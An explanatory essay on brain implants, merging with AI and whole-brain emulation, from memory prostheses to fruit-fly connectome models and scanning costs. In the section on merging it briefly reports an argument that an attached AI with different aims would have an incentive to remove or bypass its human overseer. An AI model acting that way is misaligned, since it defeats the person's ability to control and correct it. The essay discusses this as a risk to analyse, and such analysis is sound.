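1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs in which only part of the work can be sped up. Suppose someone spends an hour on a problem, with 48 minutes of thinking and 12 minutes of typing and reading, so that communication takes up 20% of the time. A link ten times as fast would cut the hour to just over 49 minutes, a speed-up of 1.22 times. Even an infinitely fast link would leave the 48 minutes of thinking, for a speed-up of only 1.25 times. A faster link could double the speed only if communication took up at least half the time, and could give a tenfold gain only if it took up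 at least 90%.

The 20% is only an illustration, and for some people the share is far higher. When Card's participant wanted to talk to his family, slow communication was almost his only difficulty, and his implant made him several times faster. Most healthy people can send words to a machine about four times as fast without an implant, by dictating instead of typing on a phone. By Zheng and Meister's method, typing on a phone at 36 words a minute comes to about 3 bits a second, and talking at 160 words a minute comes to about 13.

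The best objection to this calculation is that it assumes people would keep working in the same way, but people change how they work when information becomes easier to get. Someone who would never have gone to a library to check a date will look it up on a phone, and then check twenty more. With an implant that answered as quickly as their own memory, people might ask hundreds of small questions an hour and take on problems they would now avoid. So 1.25 is a limit on doing the same job faster, and the total gain could be larger. But the extra gain would come from the information in the computer and how well the person understands its answers, and only partly from speed.

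### Bostrom's and Shulman's objections

Bostrom's first objection to this route is the health risk of implants. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than similar patients without them on tests such as verbal fluency and verbal memory. A patient may well accept that for relief from tremor, but a healthy person who can use a screen has much less reason to. This objection will probably weaken with time, because the recent trials have gone fairly well and an implant inserted through a blood vessel avoids opening the skull.

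Bostrom's point about the eyes will last longer. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to about 100 million bits a second, some ten million times what a person uses. Bostrom argued that the slow part of reading is working out what the text means, and that more data would do little unless someone also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it.

Bostrom's point that each brain represents concepts in its own way is also a problem for downloading knowledge. A device can't simply copy the concept of inflation from an economist's neurons into a student's the way one computer copies a file from another.

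One reply is that software can learn each brain's code, and there is some evidence for this. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues had people listen to 16 hours of stories in a brain scanner and trained a decoder on each person. Each decoder could then recover the gist of new stories, and of stories the person only imagined. A decoder trained on one person worked very badly on another, as Bostrom would have predicted. But in 2025 Tang and Alexander Huth adapted a decoder to a new person with only about an hour of scanning, so different brains must have a good deal in common.

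All of this work reads the brain. Downloading knowledge would require writing ideas into it, and nobody has a comparable way to learn how to do that. Jiang argues that downloading is the wrong way to think about physical skills. A pianist's skill lies partly in the fit between brain activity and a particular pair of hands, with their own muscles, reach and sense of touch. Copying the activity into someone with different hands would not give them the skill, though stimulation might help them learn it faster. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and concepts directly.

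Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, thinks bandwidth is the wrong target because the bottleneck is the speed of human thinking (*Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, 2023). He adds that adult brains are hard to enhance because much of the difference in ability between people arises early in life, while the brain is developing.

Shulman's point about thinking speed agrees with most of the evidence above. His point about development is weaker than it looks, because an added device can sometimes make up for a difference that arose during development. Differences in eyesight, for example, arise largely while the eye is growing, but glasses work well on adults. Shulman has given a good reason to doubt that an implant could retune an adult brain into a much better one, but he hasn't ruled out attaching something useful to the brain as it is.

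### Memory prostheses

Extra working memory might be the most promising thing to attach. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, and for most people it has room for only a few items. A mathematician halfway through a proof, for example, may forget an earlier step and have to go back for it. A two-way link could detect that the step was missing and restore it at once. This would help with thinking itself, so neither the 10-bit estimate nor the speed-up calculation rules it out.

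Storage would be easy. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes. The hard part would be working out what information the person needs and delivering it in a form their brain can use.

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the nearest thing to such a device. The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, is essential for forming new memories. The team worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. Meanwhile, the team recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus and built a model of how activity in one part led to activity in the other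 when the patient remembered correctly. In later trials, the team used the model to stimulate the second part with that patient's own pattern as each picture appeared.

Stimulation improved performance on the short-term task by about 37%. It also improved performance by about 35% on a second test, in which patients had to recognise pictures they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers was less impressive. Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler method with 14 epilepsy patients, looking for patterns that went with categories of picture, such as animals or tools, and stimulating with those patterns. Memory changed noticeably in about 22% of the cases they tested, and in almost 40% when they stimulated both sides of the brain in people with poor memory. The result is weaker than it would be if those percentages counted only improvements rather than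 any noticeable change.

Other groups have also had mixed results. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) used software to detect when a patient was about to fail to store a word, and stimulated the side of the brain at those moments. Recall rose by about 15%. But Jacobs, Miller and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region without matching the pulses to the patient's brain activity, and made memory worse. The timing and pattern of the stimulation matter a lot.

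The 37% does not show a gain in intelligence. The patients had epilepsy, which often harms memory, and the tasks used pictures in a hospital. The device also stored nothing itself. It helped the hippocampus do its usual job, which is very different from supplying a mathematician with a forgotten step in a proof. Such devices might still do more than repair damage. Bostrom described an earlier experiment in which a similar implant raised rats above their normal performance on a task that required remembering which of two levers to press. No trial has shown a similar effect in healthy people.

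### Linking brains to each other

Even if one brain is hard to improve, several linked brains might do better together, as a form of collective intelligence. Researchers have built a few such links, all very simple.

Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues (2013), in *A brain-to-brain interface for real-time sharing of sensorimotor information*, connected the brains of pairs of rats. One rat saw a light that showed which of two levers to press, and electrodes recorded its brain activity as it chose. A computer turned the recording into pulses in the brain of a second rat, which had the same two levers but no light. The second rat picked the correct lever up to about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

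Human versions have avoided surgery. *BrainNet* (2019) linked people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two players could see whether a falling block needed turning, and each answered yes or no by looking at one of two flashing lights. Scalp electrodes detected which light each was looking at. The third player controlled the block but couldn't see where it had to fit. Yes was sent as a magnetic pulse to the back of this player's head that made them see a flash of light, and no as a weaker pulse that produced no flash. Five groups averaged about 81% correct. When the researchers made one sender unreliable, the receivers learned to trust the other.

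That last result is interesting, because any intelligent group has to weigh up its sources. But each sender used a lot of equipment to pass on one bit per decision. Unlike the rats, the senders could have said "turn it", which would have been quicker and more accurate.

A stronger link between people would face Bostrom's translation problem twice, in reading the sender's idea and in writing it into the receiver's brain. The reader of niplav's post who wanted to wire people together suggested using narrow AI systems as translators. If those worked, groups might waste less time on misunderstandings. But each member would still have to think about what arrived, and most people would not say that the main problem with large meetings is too little incoming information.

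### What "merging" could mean

People who talk about merging with AI rarely say what they mean. niplav looked for a clear account and found none, which is worrying given that Musk built a company on the idea. There are at least three versions of it, and each depends on different assumptions.

The most modest is faster interaction, and niplav thinks that most proposals amount to this. A person at a keyboard can already do nearly everything that a person with an implant could, such as giving an AI feedback or inspecting its workings, but the implant makes it quicker. niplav calls this an advantage by a constant factor. If implants make people twice as good at supervising an AI system, the advantage disappears once the system becomes twice as capable. With the factor of 1.25 from the earlier example, it would disappear sooner.

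Urban had a closer link in mind, with the AI as an added part of the brain. In this view, people already combine a limbic system, which is involved in emotion and drives, with a cortex that does most of the reasoning, and AI could become a further layer. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post in favour of enhancing people, suggests that humans might become "the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small brain region involved in fear and other emotions. niplav objects to the comparison because the limbic system and the cortex evolved together in one body, and neither is a much cleverer agent with goals of its own. An advanced AI could be such an agent, and it could have reasons to get round the person it was attached to.

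In another version, human judgement becomes part of an AI system. niplav describes a setup in which the AI proposes outcomes, a person's brain activity indicates how good each one is, and the AI pursues the outcomes that score best. Alternatively, a person could do the long-term planning while the AI handled shorter tasks. These arrangements might make an AI system safer, but they don't make people more intelligent. They also give the AI an incentive to remove or bypass the person if its aims differ from the person's. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned with the person or doesn't push a single goal as far as it can.

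### What the person adds once the AI is abler

While an AI system is weaker than its user, it makes sense to think of it as an extension of them. niplav points out that once the AI is better at most of the task, the person becomes the bottleneck, because the AI has to wait for them and translate its ideas into terms they can follow. A company or country that left the person out could move faster.

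This has already happened in chess. For some years after computers had beaten the world champion, a good player working with a program could still beat a program alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner has almost nothing to add, and a better connection between them would not change that. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* linked to a general version of this idea, in which each field passes through a "cyborg period" when people and AI together beat AI alone, before AI alone pulls ahead. The length of this period will differ between fields, and it could be long where success depends on trust or on knowing what particular people want.

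Shulman thinks that in AI research, the available kinds of enhancement would let people keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. AI would go on improving while the human brain stayed much the same, until the combined system was basically an AI system. The premise that a person linked to an AI could keep pace looks like the weakest of the four, because even with a perfect implant, the person's contribution would stay fixed while the AI's kept growing.

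Timing is also a problem. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post, guesses that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that people would lose control of AI in about six. It acknowledges that the upgrade would then come too late, and calls for work to change those timelines. One commenter, who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI, had come to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. Another put the chance of an upgrade within about 15 years at essentially zero, and argued that human testing would take that long even for a method that already worked on chimpanzees. These are all guesses, but nothing in the current trials supports the shorter ones.

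Even if the AI did all the work, a person could still contribute by deciding what the combined system should aim for. This would take very little bandwidth, since approving or rejecting a plan is a single bit, but deciding well requires understanding the plan first, which is slow. Shulman sees more promise in using any enhancement early, so that somewhat more capable people make better decisions about the first AGI systems while people still control those decisions. He also suggests that if implants could show whether someone was lying, American and Chinese leaders could use them to check that they each meant to keep an AI treaty.

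## What counts as a brain emulation, and which existing models qualify

Brain implants are limited by the speed of biological thinking, and whole-brain emulation would remove that limit. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had emulated a fruit fly's brain. Other researchers have modelled a worm's nervous system and a network with as many neurons as a human brain. None of these models meets the usual criteria for an emulation, though some come much closer than others.

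### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use some simple mathematics to separate emulation from simulation. A brain has an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next under a rule f that also takes in the brain's inputs I. Another rule, g, turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has a state X, a rule F for how that state changes, and a rule G for what it outputs. It simulates a brain if, when it starts from a matching state and gets the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It also emulates the brain if each of its states matches a brain state and, under that matching, F is the same rule as f, which governs how the brain's state changes.

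Taken strictly, this definition would rule out any model of a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, in which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that passed would behave as the original might have, though not exactly as it did. It could also run faster or slower than the original.

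Zanichelli and colleagues use the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory, or report that it wasn't there.

People invent memories too, so an emulation would sometimes get its childhood wrong, but it would tend to make the same mistakes as the person. The diary model can't do this because a diary contains so little information about the writer's brain. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, a diary of a million words holds about 6 million bits, or less than one bit for every 15 million synapses.

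### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out a ladder of achievements, from an inventory of the brain's parts to the survival of a particular person.

| Level | Name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, and how they interact |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
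| 3 | Functional emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as being awake or in deep sleep |
| 4 | Generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning of a typical member of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like one particular brain than any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role | The ability to fill a person's role, such as a job |
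| 6b | Mind | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1 and 2 are milestones on the way to an emulation. The authors concentrate on levels 1 to 5 because the last three are poorly understood and hard to test. They also doubt that these levels follow neatly from the others. Level 6a in particular looks out of place, since AI built from scratch can already do parts of many jobs without resembling anyone's brain.

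Level 5 is demanding even for a fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, genetically identical flies have stable individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. A model of an individual fly would have to turn the way that fly did. To check this, researchers would have to record the fly's behaviour before killing it to map its brain. They very rarely have wiring and activity data from the same animal.

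### How much detail a model can leave out

Every practical plan for emulation assumes that a model can ignore detail below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Software that runs old console games can ignore the exact voltages in the console's chips, because small changes in voltage don't alter the ones and zeros. But in turbulent water, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones can't predict the large ones.

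Whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain is like turbulence, where small details affect large-scale behavior at every scale. Engineers design computers so that small fluctuations don't matter, but nobody designed the brain, so there is no guarantee that an emulation can ignore details below a certain scale.

Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at a 2007 workshop on how much detail an emulation would need. Most chose a level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks voltages, ion channels (the pores that let charge in and out of a cell) and chemical concentrations inside each neuron. Two thought less detail might be enough, and another two thought early emulations might have to model the state or arrangement of groups of proteins.

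Experiments since then have had mixed results. In one worm study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. This is a problem for models made only from a connectome, but less so for emulation in general, because a model could include those chemicals without tracking every molecule.

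Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues simulated the circuits that control a fly's legs. The wiring map did not include the neurons' electrical properties, so the team tried many plausible values. Most of the simulations gave similar results, according to The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. The exact values may not matter much for producing a steady rhythm, but they could matter more for reproducing a stored memory.

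### Minimum criteria

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven features: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail in each neuron, neuromodulation and timing. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. The grades range from pure simulations, which might have random wiring, identical neurons and fixed connections, to models with a complete and verified connectome, many cell types, interacting neuromodulators, and connections that grow and disappear.

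The authors set a minimum on these scales that a model must reach to count as an emulation. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives his own version in plainer words, arguing that any emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity based on these, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has all four. A model that did might still be inaccurate, because the minimum only concerns what the model contains, and how well it matches a real brain is measured separately.

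Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. This threshold sensibly excludes small circuits, but it can mislead because it doesn't depend on which neurons are missing. About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and only 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A model of the human brain could therefore leave out half the cortex and still qualify.

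### Worm models

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986, but there is still no working emulation of it. Critics often cite this as evidence against the whole field. Schons replies that the worm is harder to study than its neuron count suggests, because it bends and swings its head so much that software loses track of its neurons. The best recordings cover only about half of them.

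OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, linked a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated body that could crawl. Signals went from the neurons to the body but not back. The team had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate others from related channels in other species.

BAAIWorm (2024) built on this work and let the simulated worm's movements change what it sensed. Its neurons are unusually detailed, with 14 types of ion channel, and its body has 96 muscles. The worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. When the researchers removed the connections between neurons, it no longer moved forward properly, so its movement depended partly on those connections.

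BAAIWorm includes only 136 neurons, about 45% of the worm's total, and reproduces one kind of behaviour. The team checked five of its neuron models against electrical recordings and used those five to set the values for the rest. It also chose the properties of the connections to make the network's activity match recordings, and other values might have matched just as well. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no worm model includes neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules. The worm has more than 300 of them.

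Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Although they predict what happens inside the animal, they are a simulation rather than an emulation, because they learned patterns in the activity without using the neural connections that produce it.

### The 2024 fly model

The strongest evidence that behaviour can be derived from wiring is the model Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It contains more than 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, and the synapses between them. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has and whether they excite or inhibit.

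The team fitted only one number, a scaling factor for the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They then stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies.

The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. Its results also suggested that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and good evidence that wiring determines much of how these circuits behave. The figures come from the Zanichelli report, of which Shiu is also an author. Futurism reported 95% accuracy and said that the model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour, but the 2024 model had no body.

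Feeding and grooming are a small part of what a fly does. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent, so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. The model's neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many real neurons are active all the time. An inhibitory signal therefore has no effect on a model neuron unless another signal is already driving that neuron. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and treats dopamine as ordinary excitation.

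The fly model includes about 91% of the brain's neurons, so it only just counts as a whole brain. It leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. If the total included the nerve cord's neurons, the model's share would fall to about 77%.

### Eon's fly in a simulated body

Eon, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected his model to a simulated body in March 2026. In the company's video, the simulated fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain", according to Futurism.

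Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more careful account. Every 15 milliseconds, software turns events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The brain model computes how other neurons respond. The software then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and uses it to steer the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

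The brain model sends commands, and separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, turn them into leg movements. Two neurons control turning, another controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons would affect the movement. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body, and they work in groups.

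Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. That is a fair way to build a demonstration, but the walk, the most lifelike thing in the video, comes from the added programs. Eon also calls the fly's vision "decorative" for now, because it has little effect on behaviour, and says that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

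When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released the brain model's code but not the link to the body, which was the new part. A blogger who tried to reproduce the fly in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* had hoped that tasting sugar made it walk forward, but concluded that Eon was directly stimulating a neuron that triggers walking. Nobody seems to have confirmed this conclusion, but if it is right, the fly's search for food is much less impressive.

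### Why a lifelike animal is weak evidence

Brunton's team showed the problem two weeks after Eon's announcement. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the virtual fly walked like a real one, even though its simulated brain was that of a worm, which has no legs.

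Training can compensate for an incorrect brain model because even 300 connected neurons produce varied activity, which a flexible enough program can learn to turn into almost any movement. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter that a random network might also produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body as Eon did.

A test of a brain model is useful only if a wrong model would probably fail it. Suppose a correct model would produce a convincing walk 95% of the time, and a badly wrong one 90% of the time. Seeing a convincing walk would then multiply the odds that the model is correct by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

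One such test is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives. The visual model that Eon borrowed did well on a similar test, since its results depended heavily on having the correct connections, but it hardly affects the behaviour of Eon's fly. Another good test is to predict something new and look for it in living animals. Brunton's leg simulations predicted that certain neurons would cause rhythmic leg movements, and real flies waved their legs when her colleagues switched those neurons on.

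Shiu accepted much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### Flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026, researchers from Janelia, Cambridge and Google published the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons. The connectome includes the nerve cord, so a model can follow signals from the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. That removes one of the gaps Eon had to fill by hand.

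Hobbyists began putting the fly brain map into games within days. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported versions that played Doom and Super Mario 64. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to put a fly into Minecraft in about two days. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, said that the simulated neurons controlled every turn, but outsiders couldn't check this because Smith had not yet released his code. It also said that whole-brain emulation was becoming possible as a personal project, but running a model based on a map is not the same as emulating a brain. A single graphics processor can now run a simple model of an insect's nervous system, though the map itself took ten years to make.

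The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most had no complete loop from sensing to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The creator of the fly version of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said that it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others, so it was making little use of what it saw.

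Some other projects added a flexible trained program to the connectome, and that program can then produce most of the behavior, as in Brunton's experiment. Others trained the network itself to play the game. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in both cases. He enjoyed the demonstrations and thinks they may lead to some real science, but says getting an intact connectome to sense and act by itself is still a research problem.

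### A network the size of a human brain

Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran between 65 and about 120 times slower than real time, depending on how active the neurons were. Schons says it covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours at the slowest speed. It doesn't qualify as a brain emulation because of its wiring, though its slowness alone wouldn't rule it out.

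Nobody has a connectome of a human brain, so the team estimated one from scans of a living person. MRI scans showed roughly how many neurons were in each cube of tissue three millimetres across, and a related type of scan showed how strongly the cubes were connected. A cube holds about two million neurons on average, and the scans can't show which of them connects to which, so the team used statistical rules to fill in those connections. It also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons thinks is five to ten times too few.

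The simulation's activity matched brain scans of a person judging pictures quite well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But the team had adjusted the model to fit scans from this kind of task, and a scan averages over so many neurons that very different wiring could produce the same result. The simulation was a valuable test of whether computers can handle a network this large, but the network was not a copy of anyone's brain.

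### How the models compare

| Model | At least 90% of neurons | Wiring from a real map | Neuromodulation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | No, about 45% | Yes, with fitted strengths | No neuropeptides | None shown |
| Shiu's fly | Yes, for the brain alone | Yes, with one scaling factor | Treated as ordinary excitation | No |
| Eon's fly | As above | As above | Largely missing | Largely missing |
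| Game-playing flies | Yes, if they use the full map | Yes, but some retrain the strengths | None shown | Training for the game, not a fly's own learning |
| Fudan simulation | Yes | No, estimated from scans | None shown | None shown |

Shiu's model is the strongest candidate for a step toward an emulation, because it combines a nearly complete brain with wiring mapped from a real one and has correctly predicted results in living flies. On the 2008 ladder, it has most of a level 2 database and a small part of what level 3 requires. It falls short of level 3 because it has no waking or sleeping state and no activity until someone stimulates it.

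A frozen model, meaning one whose connections don't change, cannot reach Level 4. A frozen copy of a person might answer a question correctly, but it could not form a lasting memory of being asked.

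## What it takes to emulate a human brain

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report's findings, identifies a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain models. To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to map its structure, find out how its neurons behave and how experience changes them, and run the result on a computer. Mapping would be an enormous job, but researchers broadly know how to do it. Recording every neuron in a human brain looks physically impossible with any known method. Researchers would therefore have to infer much of the neurons' behaviour from dead tissue, and nobody has yet shown how to do that well.

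### Scanning the tissue

Mapping happens after death. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain to preserve its structure, then remove it and cut it up. The images must be sharp enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Researchers usually aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Electron microscopes are easily sharp enough. In one common method, a machine shaves the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and the microscope images them one by one. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 electron beams at once and can capture 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but downtime and sample changes lower the average to between 100 and 200 million.

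A microscope capturing 200 million voxels a second would need about 80 years to image a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels 10 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore allow four years for 20 microscopes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times as much, and would take one microscope 190,000 years. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

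Light microscopes are much cheaper, but the physics of light stops them from resolving details smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed it in a gel that swells in water, like the absorbent material in nappies, and stretches the tissue evenly in every direction. A 16-fold expansion widens a 20-nanometre detail to 320 nanometres, which an ordinary light microscope can resolve.

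A method called LICONN has shown that this works well enough to trace connections. Its developers imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain would therefore take about 900,000 microscope-years, nearly five times as long as with electron microscopes.

LICONN was slow because its developers used a standard microscope, which captured about 17 million voxels a second. Another light microscope for expanded tissue, ExA-SPIM, captures 946 million, or about 56 times as many. At that speed, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. But ExA-SPIM resolves details no smaller than 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. The estimate therefore depends on combining similar speed with LICONN's sharpness, which Zanichelli and colleagues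 think engineers could do. Engineers would also have to handle about 5,000 litres of gel for one human brain, because expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 4,096.

Expansion also makes it easier to see molecules. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show the shape of a synapse but very little about the receptors and other proteins in it. In expanded tissue, researchers can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, and one team has labelled more than 20 in a single mouse sample by staining it repeatedly. Each extra round of staining requires imaging the tissue again. Researchers also have to decide which molecules matter before they scan, and if they choose wrongly there may be no usable tissue left, which is a good reason to practise on many mice before scanning a particular person.

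X-rays can image much thicker pieces of tissue. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take a little over two years. But its images resolve details of about 300 nanometres, so they will show cells and long fibres but not synapses. Other researchers have used X-rays to see individual synapses in small samples, but not yet at a useful speed.

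### Tracing and proofreading

Software turns the images into a connectome by following each neuron from one image to the next. Even small error rates cause a lot of trouble. A nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. Software that made one mistake per 10,000 images would average five mistakes over that millimetre, and its chance of tracing the fibre perfectly would be less than 1%. Some mistakes split one neuron into pieces and others merge two neurons into one, and people have to find and fix both kinds.

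This proofreading took 33 person-years for a fruit fly's brain. Mammalian neurons take much longer to proofread because they are larger and have more branches. Schons says a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In the largest piece of human brain scanned at this resolution, about one cubic millimetre, software identified some 16,000 cells. Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells. At 3.5 hours each, all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. The true figure would probably be higher, because the reviewers corrected only the parts of neurons inside the block, and most neurons extend beyond it.

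The total cost of reconstructing a neuron has nonetheless fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. The State of Brain Emulation Report summary shows it heading towards $1 by 2030. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron and $86 billion at $1. Reducing the total to about $1 billion would require a cost of one cent a neuron, a 10,000-fold fall from $100, compared with a 165-fold fall over the past four decades.

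Much of the hope for such a fall rests on PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise what real neurons look like. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting cell looks, and the system rejects implausible joins. Schons says this cuts human proofreading time by a factor of about 80, to one hour for every 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue.

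If those are hours of human work, as the comparison suggests, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million, or a year's work for 3,700 people. A large, well-funded project could manage that. A human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, or a year's work for nine million people. PATHFINDER may have nearly solved the problem for mice, but a human connectome needs software that almost never needs a person's help.

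E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins into brain cells. Each neuron makes its own combination, which works as a barcode, and fluorescent labels make the barcode visible. If a slice is damaged, software can then match the two ends of a neuron across the gap. In a sample of about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with these barcodes than with a single-colour label.

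Each added protein doubles the number of possible barcodes, so 25 proteins, each either present or absent, would give about 34 million. A human brain has far more neurons than that, so thousands of neurons would share each barcode. Most of them would be far apart, however, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Delivery is a bigger problem, because an advanced virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. The cells also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, whereas PATHFINDER needs only the images.

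None of the projects these researchers describe has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme that includes efforts to map about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2% to 3% of the total. One of these efforts lost its expected public funding in 2025, though the technical work seemed to be continuing.

### Recording living neurons

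A connectome shows where signals can go. To find out what neurons do with them, researchers have to record activity in a living brain. Calcium imaging, which covers the most cells, uses neurons that carry a gene for a protein that glows when they are active. It is slow, typically taking 1 to 30 images a second, so it misses many individual spikes. Electrodes can catch every spike, but only from a few thousand neurons at most. Newer proteins that respond directly to voltage may eventually combine speed with coverage. In mice, researchers have used them to follow more than 300 neurons at 400 images a second for 20 minutes.

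Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which is easier to image because it is transparent, and about half of a worm's neurons. Whole-brain recordings of the fish capture only 1 to 4 images a second, and faster methods cover less than a tenth of its brain.

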